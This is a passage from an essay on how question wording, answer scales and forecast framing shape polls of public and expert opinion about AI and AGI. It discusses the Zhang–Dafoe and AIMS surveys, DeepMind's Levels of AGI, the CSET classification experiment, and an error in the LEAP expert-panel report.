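Researchers have done proper split-ballot experiments with more basic terms. In their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe listed ten technologies and asked each person which of them used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", showing each person only one of the four terms. According to the questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B*, everyone had an equal chance of seeing each term, so about 500 people saw each one.

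Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the word affected how often people selected each technology. Even if the word made no difference, ten tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tests are independent). They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result had to reach the 0.5% level (GovAI, *Appendix C*). The word made a difference for most of the technologies.

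The word "AI" made people think of some products much more readily than others. Most respondents who saw it selected virtual assistants and driverless cars, but most did not select Google Search or Google Translate, which also used AI. Someone asked what "AI" can do may therefore think of a virtual assistant and overlook the translation software they use every week.

A word can change what people picture without changing their opinion. In another experiment in the same survey, described in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether AI, robots, or both "require careful management", choosing the wording at random. The differences between the versions were too small to distinguish from zero. But hardly anyone objects to managing things carefully, and more than eight in ten people agreed overall, which left little room for any version to score higher.

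*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), by Markus Langer and colleagues, describes two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on systems that make or support decisions. The term used for the system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. The researchers had noticed that earlier studies gave comparable technology different names, including "a computer program" and "a well-trained algorithm". Those names might partly explain the studies' apparently conflicting findings about whether people trust such systems.

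These terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so some of the difference in answers may not be a framing effect. "Computer program" also covers a simple calculator, so people could reasonably assume that an unspecified program is less complex than an unspecified AI. People who already know exactly what a system does should learn little from whether it is called a program or an AI. Most poll respondents don't know this, so they use the name as evidence about the system.

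### Describing AI as if it were a person

Some descriptions make AI sound more human. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll of 805 people described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults the same question and estimated that 48% of the public expected more good. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might make people imagine a hostile machine.

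The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. Rethink Priorities offered more answer choices, recruited its respondents differently and asked after the release of GPT-4. Support for a federal agency to regulate AI was also higher in the later poll, at 70% compared with 55%, although the question's wording was almost the same. If differences other than wording can produce most of that 15-point gap, the description of AI probably doesn't explain all of the 39-point gap in optimism.

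*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested human-like language in a controlled experiment. The researchers asked Americans for their views on AI, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read and then asked again. Two of the four main groups read about large language models and two about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. For each topic, one version of the articles used human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced them with neutral ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After excluding people who did badly on a comprehension test, the researchers had 815 responses.

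Hou and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it can provide evidence either that an effect exists or that it doesn't. When they combined the two topics, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no difference, and the other was inconclusive.

After reading the articles about catastrophe, people considered AI worse for society than they had before, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this result is less secure because the questions about it were different before and after the reading. The question about society stayed the same, so the experiment could evidently detect a large change of opinion.

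Two of the outcomes resemble a poll about human-level AI. Participants said whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors, and as human teachers, in 10 to 20 years. Among those who read about language models, there was weak evidence that the human-like wording affected answers about teachers, and the result for doctors was inconclusive. One weak result among so many comparisons may well be chance, but the evidence for "no effect" is weaker for these questions than for the others.

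Hou and colleagues also varied what people read beforehand, not the survey questions. By the time people answer, they may have forgotten whether they read "think" or "process" on page three. A label inside the question is much harder to miss, and a respondent who doesn't know the term has to work out what it means before answering. The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect of human-like prose, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of replacing "AGI" with "human-level AI" in a poll.

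### Some AI, or ChatGPT?

AIMS also shows what can happen when a poll names a product. The supplement asked the same people whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" were sentient and whether ChatGPT was. The Sentience Institute reports these answers:

| System in the question | Yes | Not sure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any existing robot or AI | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| ChatGPT | 10% | 37% | 53% |

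*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure, 18.8%, for the question about any existing AI.

Sentience and general intelligence are different properties. A mouse can presumably suffer but can't do office work, and an AI might do office work without feeling anything. The AIMS result is the nearest measured comparison for a poll asking whether a particular product is AGI. It can show how the two kinds of question relate, but the percentages would be different for AGI.

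ChatGPT is an existing AI, so anyone who thinks it is sentient must also think that some existing AI is sentient. If people answer consistently, the question about any AI should therefore get at least as many yeses as the question about ChatGPT. Anyone who says that no existing AI is sentient must also say no to ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT question should get at least as many noes, and it did.

If everyone in the supplement was consistent, 10% of respondents thought that ChatGPT was sentient and another 10% thought that only some other AI was. The second group may have had a particular system in mind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, suggested that the company's language model LaMDA was self-aware. Few scientists agreed, but someone who believed Lemoine could consistently say yes to "any" AI and no to ChatGPT. The supplement's definition of "robots/AIs" also included "virtual copies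 of human brains". A respondent who believed that such a copy existed would have had a much more obvious candidate for sentience than a chatbot.

The gap between the two questions therefore comes at least partly from a difference in meaning, and is not in itself a sign of bias. The same would be true of AGI. If 20% of people in a poll said that ChatGPT is AGI, 15% said so of Claude and 15% of Gemini, the share who think at least one of the three is AGI could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. It would be 20% if everyone who said yes to Claude or Gemini also said yes to ChatGPT, and 50% if nobody said yes to more than one. The share for "any existing AI" could be higher, because it covers other systems too. Headlines saying "35% believe AGI is here" and "Only 20% believe ChatGPT is AGI" could therefore both be accurate reports of public opinion on the same day.

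Real inconsistency would be easiest to spot if more people said yes about the named system than about "any AI". In ESPAI, researchers similarly gave human extinction or disempowerment a higher chance when the question specified a loss of control over AI. Naming a product in an AGI poll could also raise the number of yeses if the name reminded people of the product's successes.

Answers can also be inconsistent when "any AI" gets more yeses than ChatGPT. Suppose naming ChatGPT adds five points to its yeses by bringing good examples to mind, but 15% of people think that only some other system qualifies. "Any AI" would still come out ten points ahead. To find the effect of the name alone, a pollster could ask half the sample about "any existing AI" and the other half about "any existing AI, including ChatGPT". Both phrases cover the same systems, so a difference too large to be chance would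 be a framing effect.

Comparing separate polls is riskier, because the respondents may differ. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute asked its question about existing AI in a nationally representative sample and in a sample from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. In the representative sample 17% said yes, compared with 11% on Prolific (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Although the wording was the same, this gap is more than half the size of the gap between "any AI" and ChatGPT. The Prolific users had much more experience with AI, and 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample.

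### Rating a whole category

AIMS also asked how capable current AI was of "thinking analytically". Anthis and colleagues report that one sample gave "robots/AIs" an average of 67.1 out of 100, while a separate sample gave large language models 57.7. Each sample had more than 1,000 people. Even if the answers had been as spread out as the scale allows, the 9.4-point gap would be more than four times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

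Here the broader category doesn't have to score higher, unlike in a yes/no question about "any" AI. Someone might rate a chess program at 90, ChatGPT at 60 and a robot vacuum cleaner at 10. Their rating for "robots/AIs" would be 90 if they went by the best example, but about 53, lower than their rating for ChatGPT, if they took the average. The question doesn't specify which to use. "How close is today's AI to human ability?" has the same ambiguity, so people who agree about every individual system could still give quite different answers.

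The definitions probably widened the gap too. AIMS described robots/AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", including "computer programs that solve problems", and large language models as algorithms that can "recognize, summarize, and generate text". The first description practically defines the systems as thinking analytically, whereas the second makes them sound like office software. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both the systems and how the survey introduced them.

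In the main 2023 survey, the moral concern respondents reported also varied with the type of AI, from video game characters to human-like companion robots. The type accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The differences between almost all pairs of types were statistically significant, but more than 1,000 people rated every type, enough for even small differences to reach significance.

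### One name for many models

A product name such as "ChatGPT" can refer to different models, even though it seems more precise than "AI". When the AIMS supplement ran in mid-2023, free users of ChatGPT had GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use the more capable GPT-4. Two people could give opposite answers about ChatGPT on the same day because they had used different models. OpenAI has since replaced both. If a pollster asked "Is ChatGPT AGI?" every year and the share of people answering yes rose, the public might have relaxed its standards, or ChatGPT might have improved.

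Naming a specific model, such as GPT-4, makes clear which model the question is about, but many people who use ChatGPT don't know which model answers them. They may judge GPT-4 by its reputation or assume it is the model they have been using. The same model can also do more in one product than in another, for example if only one of them lets it search the web or run code.

Respondents may also claim to know systems they have never heard of. In the AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other systems and companies, and included three invented names: Talos Systems, Amari and a "singular classifier". Anyone who claims to recognise these is guessing or confusing them with something else. The same check would help in a poll that asked whether a less familiar model was AGI, since a "no" from someone who has never heard of the model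 is weak evidence about its abilities.

Anthis and colleagues avoided product names in the main AIMS surveys. Broad wording suits a survey that runs for years, because a product may disappear before the next round. But the phrase "currently exist" covers more systems every year, so the question's meaning changes. AI companies released much more capable models between the main survey of 2023 and the one in late 2024, yet the share of people who thought that some existing AI was sentient went from 18.8% to 17%, a change small enough to be chance. Either the new models did not seem any more sentient to people, or people's standards rose with the technology.

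### Systems the public can't use

"Any existing AI" also includes systems that a company has built but not released. LaMDA was one of these when Lemoine made his claim, so most people could not test it themselves. More recently, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model. If a poll asks whether any existing AI is AGI, the true answer could depend on an unreleased system that almost no respondents have seen.

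Given this uncertainty, someone could reasonably say yes because they expect companies to have much better unreleased systems, or no because they have seen no proof of them. They could also ignore unreleased systems and judge the chatbot on their phone. A poll would report these answers as opinions about AGI, although they partly reflect how much people trust AI companies to reveal what they have.

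In a survey, experts who share a definition of AGI may still disagree about whether it exists because they have seen different systems. An engineer at an AI company may have used an unreleased model, while a university professor has read only what the company published. The engineer may also have signed an agreement not to discuss the model, and could be reluctant to give an answer that hints at its abilities. Asking about "any AI that the public can use today" would limit the question to systems both can use, but the answers would no longer show whether experts think AGI exists anywhere.

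## What changes when people choose a level instead of yes or no?

A yes-or-no question about AGI requires each respondent to decide how capable a system must be to count, so people who agree about what a system can do may still answer differently. A graded question has respondents choose from several ordered levels of capability, and readers of the results can then decide which level counts as AGI. Graded answers are more informative if respondents can tell the levels apart, but the one relevant experiment suggests that many would struggle to do so.

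### One opinion, ten thresholds

Suppose ten people all believe that a chatbot can do 70% of office tasks as well as a trained worker. A poll asks them whether the chatbot is AGI, without defining the term. Each person would say yes only if they believed the chatbot could do at least a certain share of the tasks. Their thresholds are 40%, 50%, 60%, 65%, 75%, 80%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 100%.

Four people say yes and six say no, even though all ten agree about what the chatbot can do. If the poll had asked what share of tasks it could do, all ten would have said 70%. A newspaper might report the yes-or-no answers as a public split over what AI can do.

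Ten people who disagree about the chatbot could produce the same result. If they all set the threshold at 75% and four of them rate the chatbot at least that high, the poll again finds 40% yes. People say yes when their rating of the system is at least as high as their threshold, but the poll records neither number.

Private thresholds also make it hard to track opinion over time. If a new version of the chatbot can do 74% of the tasks, none of the original ten people changes their answer. At 76%, one person switches to yes, and at 92%, eight of the ten say yes. If the chatbot instead stays the same but everyone's threshold rises by ten points, up to a maximum of 100%, the number of yeses falls from four to three, even though people's opinion of the chatbot's abilities hasn't dropped.

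### How answer choices shift answers

The choices a pollster offers in a graded question can change the result even when the rest of the question stays the same.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In a 1970s experiment, Schuman and Presser asked two random groups about the causes of crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and about 57% of the other agreed that social conditions were more to blame. At least 17% would therefore apparently have agreed with both statements (60 + 57 − 100). A poll that asks people to agree or disagree that "today's AI is AGI" will probably count more people as believing it than a poll that uses the statement "today's AI falls short of AGI".

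Middle options attract people who would otherwise pick a side. Schuman and Presser found that offering one usually increased the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the balance between the remaining answers stayed much the same.

"Don't know" options can have an even larger effect. In the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion when the question didn't include a "don't know" option, and far fewer did when they were first asked whether they had an opinion. But later research by Jon Krosnick and colleagues found little sign that offering the option made the remaining answers more reliable, and suggested that some people choose it to save effort.

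In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 39% of respondents were "not sure" whether any existing robot or AI was sentient, while 19% said yes and 42% said no. Without the "not sure" option, the yes share could have been anywhere from 19% to 58%. People may answer "not sure" because they have never thought about the question, because they don't know what "sentient" means, or because they think some AI is a borderline case. A scale with intermediate levels would help only the last group.

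Experience with AI may also matter. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 38% of their nationally representative sample were not sure, compared with 25% of their Prolific sample, whose members had used AI more. In the Prolific sample, 64% said no, compared with 45% in the nationally representative sample.

The range of a scale can shift answers too. In 1985, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 Germans how much television they watched each day. For one group, the choices ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For the other, they ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Both scales had a boundary at two and a half hours, so the results are comparable. In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than that, compared with 37.5% in the second.

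Few people keep count of their viewing, so they estimate it, and they seem to assume that the middle of the scale describes a typical person. Hardly anyone has a precise measure of AI's ability either. A respondent who thinks today's AI is "fairly good" may pick a level near the middle of the list, regardless of its description. Adding two levels at the top could then raise the answers without changing anyone's opinion.

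### Levels of AGI

The best-known graded scheme comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose "Levels of AGI", which rate a system on two separate dimensions. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at that standard, and it has two values, narrow and general. Above Level 0, which means no AI, there are five levels of performance:

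| Level | Standard | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
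| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Rating performance separately from generality keeps a system that excels at only one task from counting as AGI. AlphaFold, for example, outperforms every scientist at one task but is still narrow. To be general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as they stood in September 2023, as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but not at most.

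The levels also show how far apart existing thresholds for AGI are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place the standard behind that claim at Level 1. They match several other well-known definitions to Level 2. Level 4 is their match for OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. People who hold these definitions could agree on a chatbot's level and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

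A poll based on this scheme would be hard to answer, because respondents would have to think of a wide range of mental work, compare the system with skilled adults in each kind, and pick the highest level it reaches for most kinds. For writing in English, for example, skilled adults are those who are fluent and literate in English. Someone who speaks no Portuguese would rate a chatbot's Portuguese far too highly if they compared it with their own.

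Uneven abilities make the last step the hardest. Suppose a system does ten equally important tasks. It is superhuman at three, expert at three, competent at two and only emerging at two. The right level depends on what "most" means:

| Meaning of "most tasks" | Tasks needed | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | Expert |
| At least 80% | 8 | Competent |
| At least 90% | 9 | Emerging |

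Morris and colleagues deliberately don't set a percentage for "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, which would make this system "Emerging". A respondent who takes "most" in its everyday sense would choose "Expert". Respondents are still using their own thresholds, but now to interpret "most" instead of "AGI".

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with making it harder to shift the standard for AGI, since a dispute about one threshold doesn't affect the rest of the scale. But it judges that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality itself into levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating it as either narrow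 or general, and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. That is more realistic, but a poll with five levels of performance and five of generality would have 25 possible answers.

Respondents would also have to estimate percentiles that researchers have mostly not measured. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concludes that existing tests don't cover the full range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. A member of the public who places a chatbot at the 90th percentile of skilled adults is therefore giving an impression, even though the answer looks like a statistic.

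### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a score instead of levels. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Drawing on a theory of human intelligence that underlies many psychological tests, they divide this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

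| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

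A pollster could describe the ten abilities, ask people to score a system on each one, and add up the points. People would have to answer more questions than with the Levels of AGI, but each question, such as "How well does it remember what you told it last week?", is easier to answer than "How does it compare with skilled adults at most mental tasks?" An uneven system is also easier to rate this way, because people can give it 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory instead of choosing one level for both.

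When a pollster adds up the scores, the total can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points could still be unable to form a lasting memory, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability. They also say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If storing long-term memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. The missing points may be much harder to gain than the earlier ones, so neither total means that GPT-5 was about halfway to AGI in time or effort.

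People who know AI only from using it would find even the individual scores difficult to give, because products often work around a model's weaknesses without users noticing. A chatbot that can process a very long conversation seems to have a good memory, and one that searches the web seems to have reliable knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and gave GPT-5 no points for storing memories. Many of its users would probably have given it several, and whether they would be wrong depends on whether the question is about the model or the product built around it.

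### Can people use a classification scheme?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on a different kind of classification. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) tested four classification schemes that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had developed in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD. The 361 respondents were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They made 1,831 classifications based on short descriptions of systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scorer and an iceberg detector.

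Schemes A, B and C each required two ratings, one for how much the system does without human involvement (autonomy) and one for how serious the consequences of its decisions could be (impact). Scheme D required nine. On average, respondents' ratings matched those of experts 51% of the time. Random guessing between three levels would be right 33% of the time, so people had learned something from the schemes, but not enough to make a single person's rating reliable.

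In the first round, everyone used scheme A, and a random half also saw a summary grid that described each combination of levels in a sentence or two. Respondents without the grid matched the experts on 43% of ratings, significantly less often than those who had it.

Aiken also concluded that descriptive names for the levels helped. Scheme C called its levels of autonomy "action", "decision" and "perception", while scheme A used "high", "medium", "low" and "none". But scheme A also had longer definitions, and CSET tested it three months earlier with a partly different set of systems, so the names may not explain the difference in results.

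Schemes B and C make a much better comparison because CSET tested them in the same round with random assignment. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* questionnaire shows that the two schemes defined autonomy identically and differed only in the names of the levels, which B called "significant", "some" and "minimal". Individual accuracy was similar under both schemes. More systems got a consistent rating under C, but Aiken attributes that mainly to the impact ratings, whose levels had the same names and definitions in both schemes. With only eight systems per scheme, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the grid but only weak evidence for descriptive names.

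Under scheme C, people also matched the experts more often on impact (73% of ratings) than on autonomy (48%). This is discouraging for AGI polls, because the levels of AGI describe what a system can do, which is closer to autonomy than to impact. People who said they were familiar with AI did no better than the others.

Most AGI polls would be harder still, because respondents have to rely on whatever they have seen or heard, while CSET gave everyone the same description of each system. There would also be no agreed expert rating to check their answers against. Even CSET's experts sometimes disagreed about these much simpler systems.

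### The nearest existing polls

No published poll seems to have asked people to place a system on the Levels of AGI or to score it on the ten abilities, and no known experiment compares either scheme with a yes-or-no question. We therefore don't know how much grading would change the results of an AGI poll. Existing polls have asked people how strongly they agree with a statement, how likely an outcome is, or when it will happen, and one LEAP question used three written scenarios of AI progress.

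Devographics' *State of AI 2025* asked software developers how much they agreed that "we will reach AGI" within ten years, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scale measures agreement, not how capable AI will be. A developer might strongly agree because they are certain AGI will arrive in year nine, or because they expect it next year. "Neutral" could mean a 50% chance, no opinion or a dislike of the question's description of AGI as "real" and "thinking". The format also encourages people to agree regardless of what the statement says.

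In *AGI-11 survey*, Mills describes an older poll that asked when AGI would arrive and offered the answers "before 2030", "2030-2049", "2050-2099", "after 2100" and "never". Respondents used their own definitions of AGI. In many of their comments, they complained about the survey's structure and suggested more or different options. These complaints were reasonable, since someone who expected AGI in 2051 had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2099, and none of the ranges included the year 2100.

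### The costs of grading

Graded questions take longer to read and answer. CSET's respondents needed almost 11 minutes on average to rate three to five systems, and their most common criticism was that the definitions were unclear. Pollsters can rarely spend that long on one topic in a general opinion poll. Many people also skip even a short definition that is always on the screen, and those who skip a table of levels will choose a level by its name. They may take "Competent" to mean "does a decent job" rather than the percentile the pollster intended.

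The boundaries between levels are also somewhat arbitrary. A system at the 89th percentile of skilled adults is "Competent" and one at the 90th is "Expert", although hardly anyone could tell them apart. If opinions cluster near a boundary, a small change in people's views can look like a big shift. Averaging the levels doesn't solve this, because it counts the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile as equal to the step from the 90th to the 99th.

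Results can also depend on the cut-off an analyst chooses. Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level. When she applied a lower cut-off of more than 50% to the same answers, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy rating more than doubled for schemes B and C and tripled for scheme D.

Journalists and pollsters often turn graded answers back into a yes or no. In a hypothetical poll on the Levels of AGI, 15% of people say that today's best system isn't general at all, 45% choose "Emerging AGI", 25% "Competent AGI", 10% "Expert AGI" and 5% something higher. A journalist could report that 85% believe some form of AGI exists, because even the lowest general level has "AGI" in its name. The figure would be 40% counting from "Competent", the level that Morris and colleagues think fits most earlier definitions, and 15% counting from "Expert".

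Merging levels can also change who is counted. Pauketat and colleagues calculate "agreement" by adding together "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree", and they leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". If 60 out of 100 people agreed to some degree, 20 disagreed and 20 had no opinion, this method would give 75% agreement (60 out of 80). It would also count "somewhat agree" as much as "strongly agree".

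In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that current methods would scale to AGI. That figure combined the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely", according to van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reported the result under a headline saying that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an "unrealistic goal". The headline omitted both the two levels of doubt and the fact that the question was about current approaches.

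## What does it mean to forecast which description other experts will choose?

A metaprediction is a forecast of what other people will say, rather than of the event itself. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members to make one by estimating what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI had made "rapid" progress. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim, and corrected it after two readers objected.

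### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reproduce the question in full. Panelists read three long descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it. An ability counted only if it cost no more than a human professional and was about as reliable as one. In outline, the descriptions were:

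| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
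| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

Each panelist then forecast what share of the panel would choose each description as "best matching" the general level of progress. On average, experts expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Superforecasters expected an average of 14% to choose "rapid", and the public expected 26%. The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar group of experts, to make the choice in December 2030 and to compare the result with these forecasts.

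### Why 23% isn't the chance of rapid progress

Suppose that every expert is certain how the vote will go: 28% for "slow", 49% for "moderate" and 23% for "rapid". The average forecast for "rapid" is then 23%, yet nobody thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will choose it. Other beliefs produce the same average:

| What every expert believes | Average forecast for "rapid" | Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" |
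|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% of the panel will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 40% chance that 56% will choose it, and otherwise 1% will | 23% | 40% |

An average of 23% is compatible with any chance of a "rapid" majority from zero to just under 46%. The chance is highest if experts see a probability of just under 46% that slightly more than half the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it (0.46 × 50% = 23%).

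*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) makes the same point with an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard posted the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum but at first couldn't persuade the institute that it had made this mistake.

The blogger titotal then took up the argument and later published it as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Murphy and colleagues had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". They described the answers in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and in the main text as the probability that "rapid" would best match the world. Even someone who reasons perfectly could give different numbers for the share and the two probabilities.

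In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is well above 23% because she thinks slower progress is more likely, and the panel might wrongly choose "rapid" in that case.

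To forecast a share, she needs to estimate how many people will vote each way. Suppose she expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. (titotal wrote 13 for the second number, but the results that follow fit 11.) The weighted average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, which is about 20 panelists, or 35%. That is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal reports it does. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 11 panelists, or about 19%, because that is the likelier of the two outcomes, even though her opinion of AI would be the same.

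The share and the probability match in one special case, when the experts are sure to agree. Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, and Bouchard wondered what someone who thought an eruption 51% likely should answer. If answers are scored by squared error, the best answer is 51%, because answering 100% risks a very large error. The institute's original interpretation would therefore have been fair if the whole panel were sure to agree on the right description. But experts already disagree about what today's AI can do, so nobody should expect the whole panel to agree in 2030.

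### What the correction could and couldn't fix

By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report and its own announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. The original version had already spread. For example, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the chance that experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

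Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that the mistake didn't greatly affect the findings, because several pieces of evidence supported each one. titotal accepted that the rest of the report didn't depend on this question, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions were about broad AI progress. People who want to know whether experts expect AI to transform the world soon are likely to pick out this result.

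The correction also can't change how panelists understood the question when they answered it. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted in the discussion that he thought it was about the chance of each scenario winning the most votes. Some explanations that Murphy and colleagues quote suggest that others misread it too. One panelist justified a forecast by giving AGI a roughly 35% chance by the end of 2030, an opinion about AI that doesn't mention the panel. Another considered how people would judge the technology and expected them to remain divided because AI would keep making surprising mistakes. If both kinds of respondent were common, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions, and the corrected description is accurate for only some of those answers.

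The misreading also makes it harder to compare groups. Murphy and colleagues treat the public's 26% as one of the few cases in which the public expected faster progress than experts did. But members of the public could have given that figure without expecting faster progress themselves. They may have expected panelists to be more easily impressed by AI, or been unsure and divided their percentages fairly evenly among the three options.

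*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reused the three descriptions in a survey of economists and other groups. This time, the survey asked for the probability that each description would be the panel's most common choice, and reminded respondents to allow for disagreement among experts. This is an improvement because the answers really are probabilities. However, they are still probabilities about a vote, while the Forecasting Research Institute's post of the same name describes the economists as giving a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing".

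The economists gave "moderate" a 47% chance, close to the 49% share that the LEAP experts had forecast. Someone who distinguished between the two questions would usually answer them differently. For example, a person confident that the vote would split 28%, 49% and 23% would give "moderate" a probability near 100%. The similar averages may mean that many respondents treat both questions as "How likely is this scenario?", but this is weak evidence because the two surveys had different respondents.

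### Is "slow progress" slow?

Bouchard originally objected to the options. The slow scenario, the lowest the institute offered, already assumes a great deal of progress, enough in Bouchard's view to make it nearly AGI. Someone who sees that much progress labelled "slow" may assume it is the least a sensible person could expect, and raise their forecast. In the German experiment on television viewing, researchers found a similar effect when they changed the range of answers.

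Bouchard cites forecasts about household robots to show that the slow scenario is ambitious. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, after the slow scenario's deadline. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimistic forecasts, expected a general-purpose humanoid robot for chores around 2035. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the robot in the slow scenario works only in some homes, is slower than most people and sometimes needs help. It could therefore arrive years before a reliable one.

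The software in the slow scenario looks much less ambitious now than when Bouchard wrote. AI agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while the scenario requires AI to finish about half of eight-hour freelance jobs by 2030.

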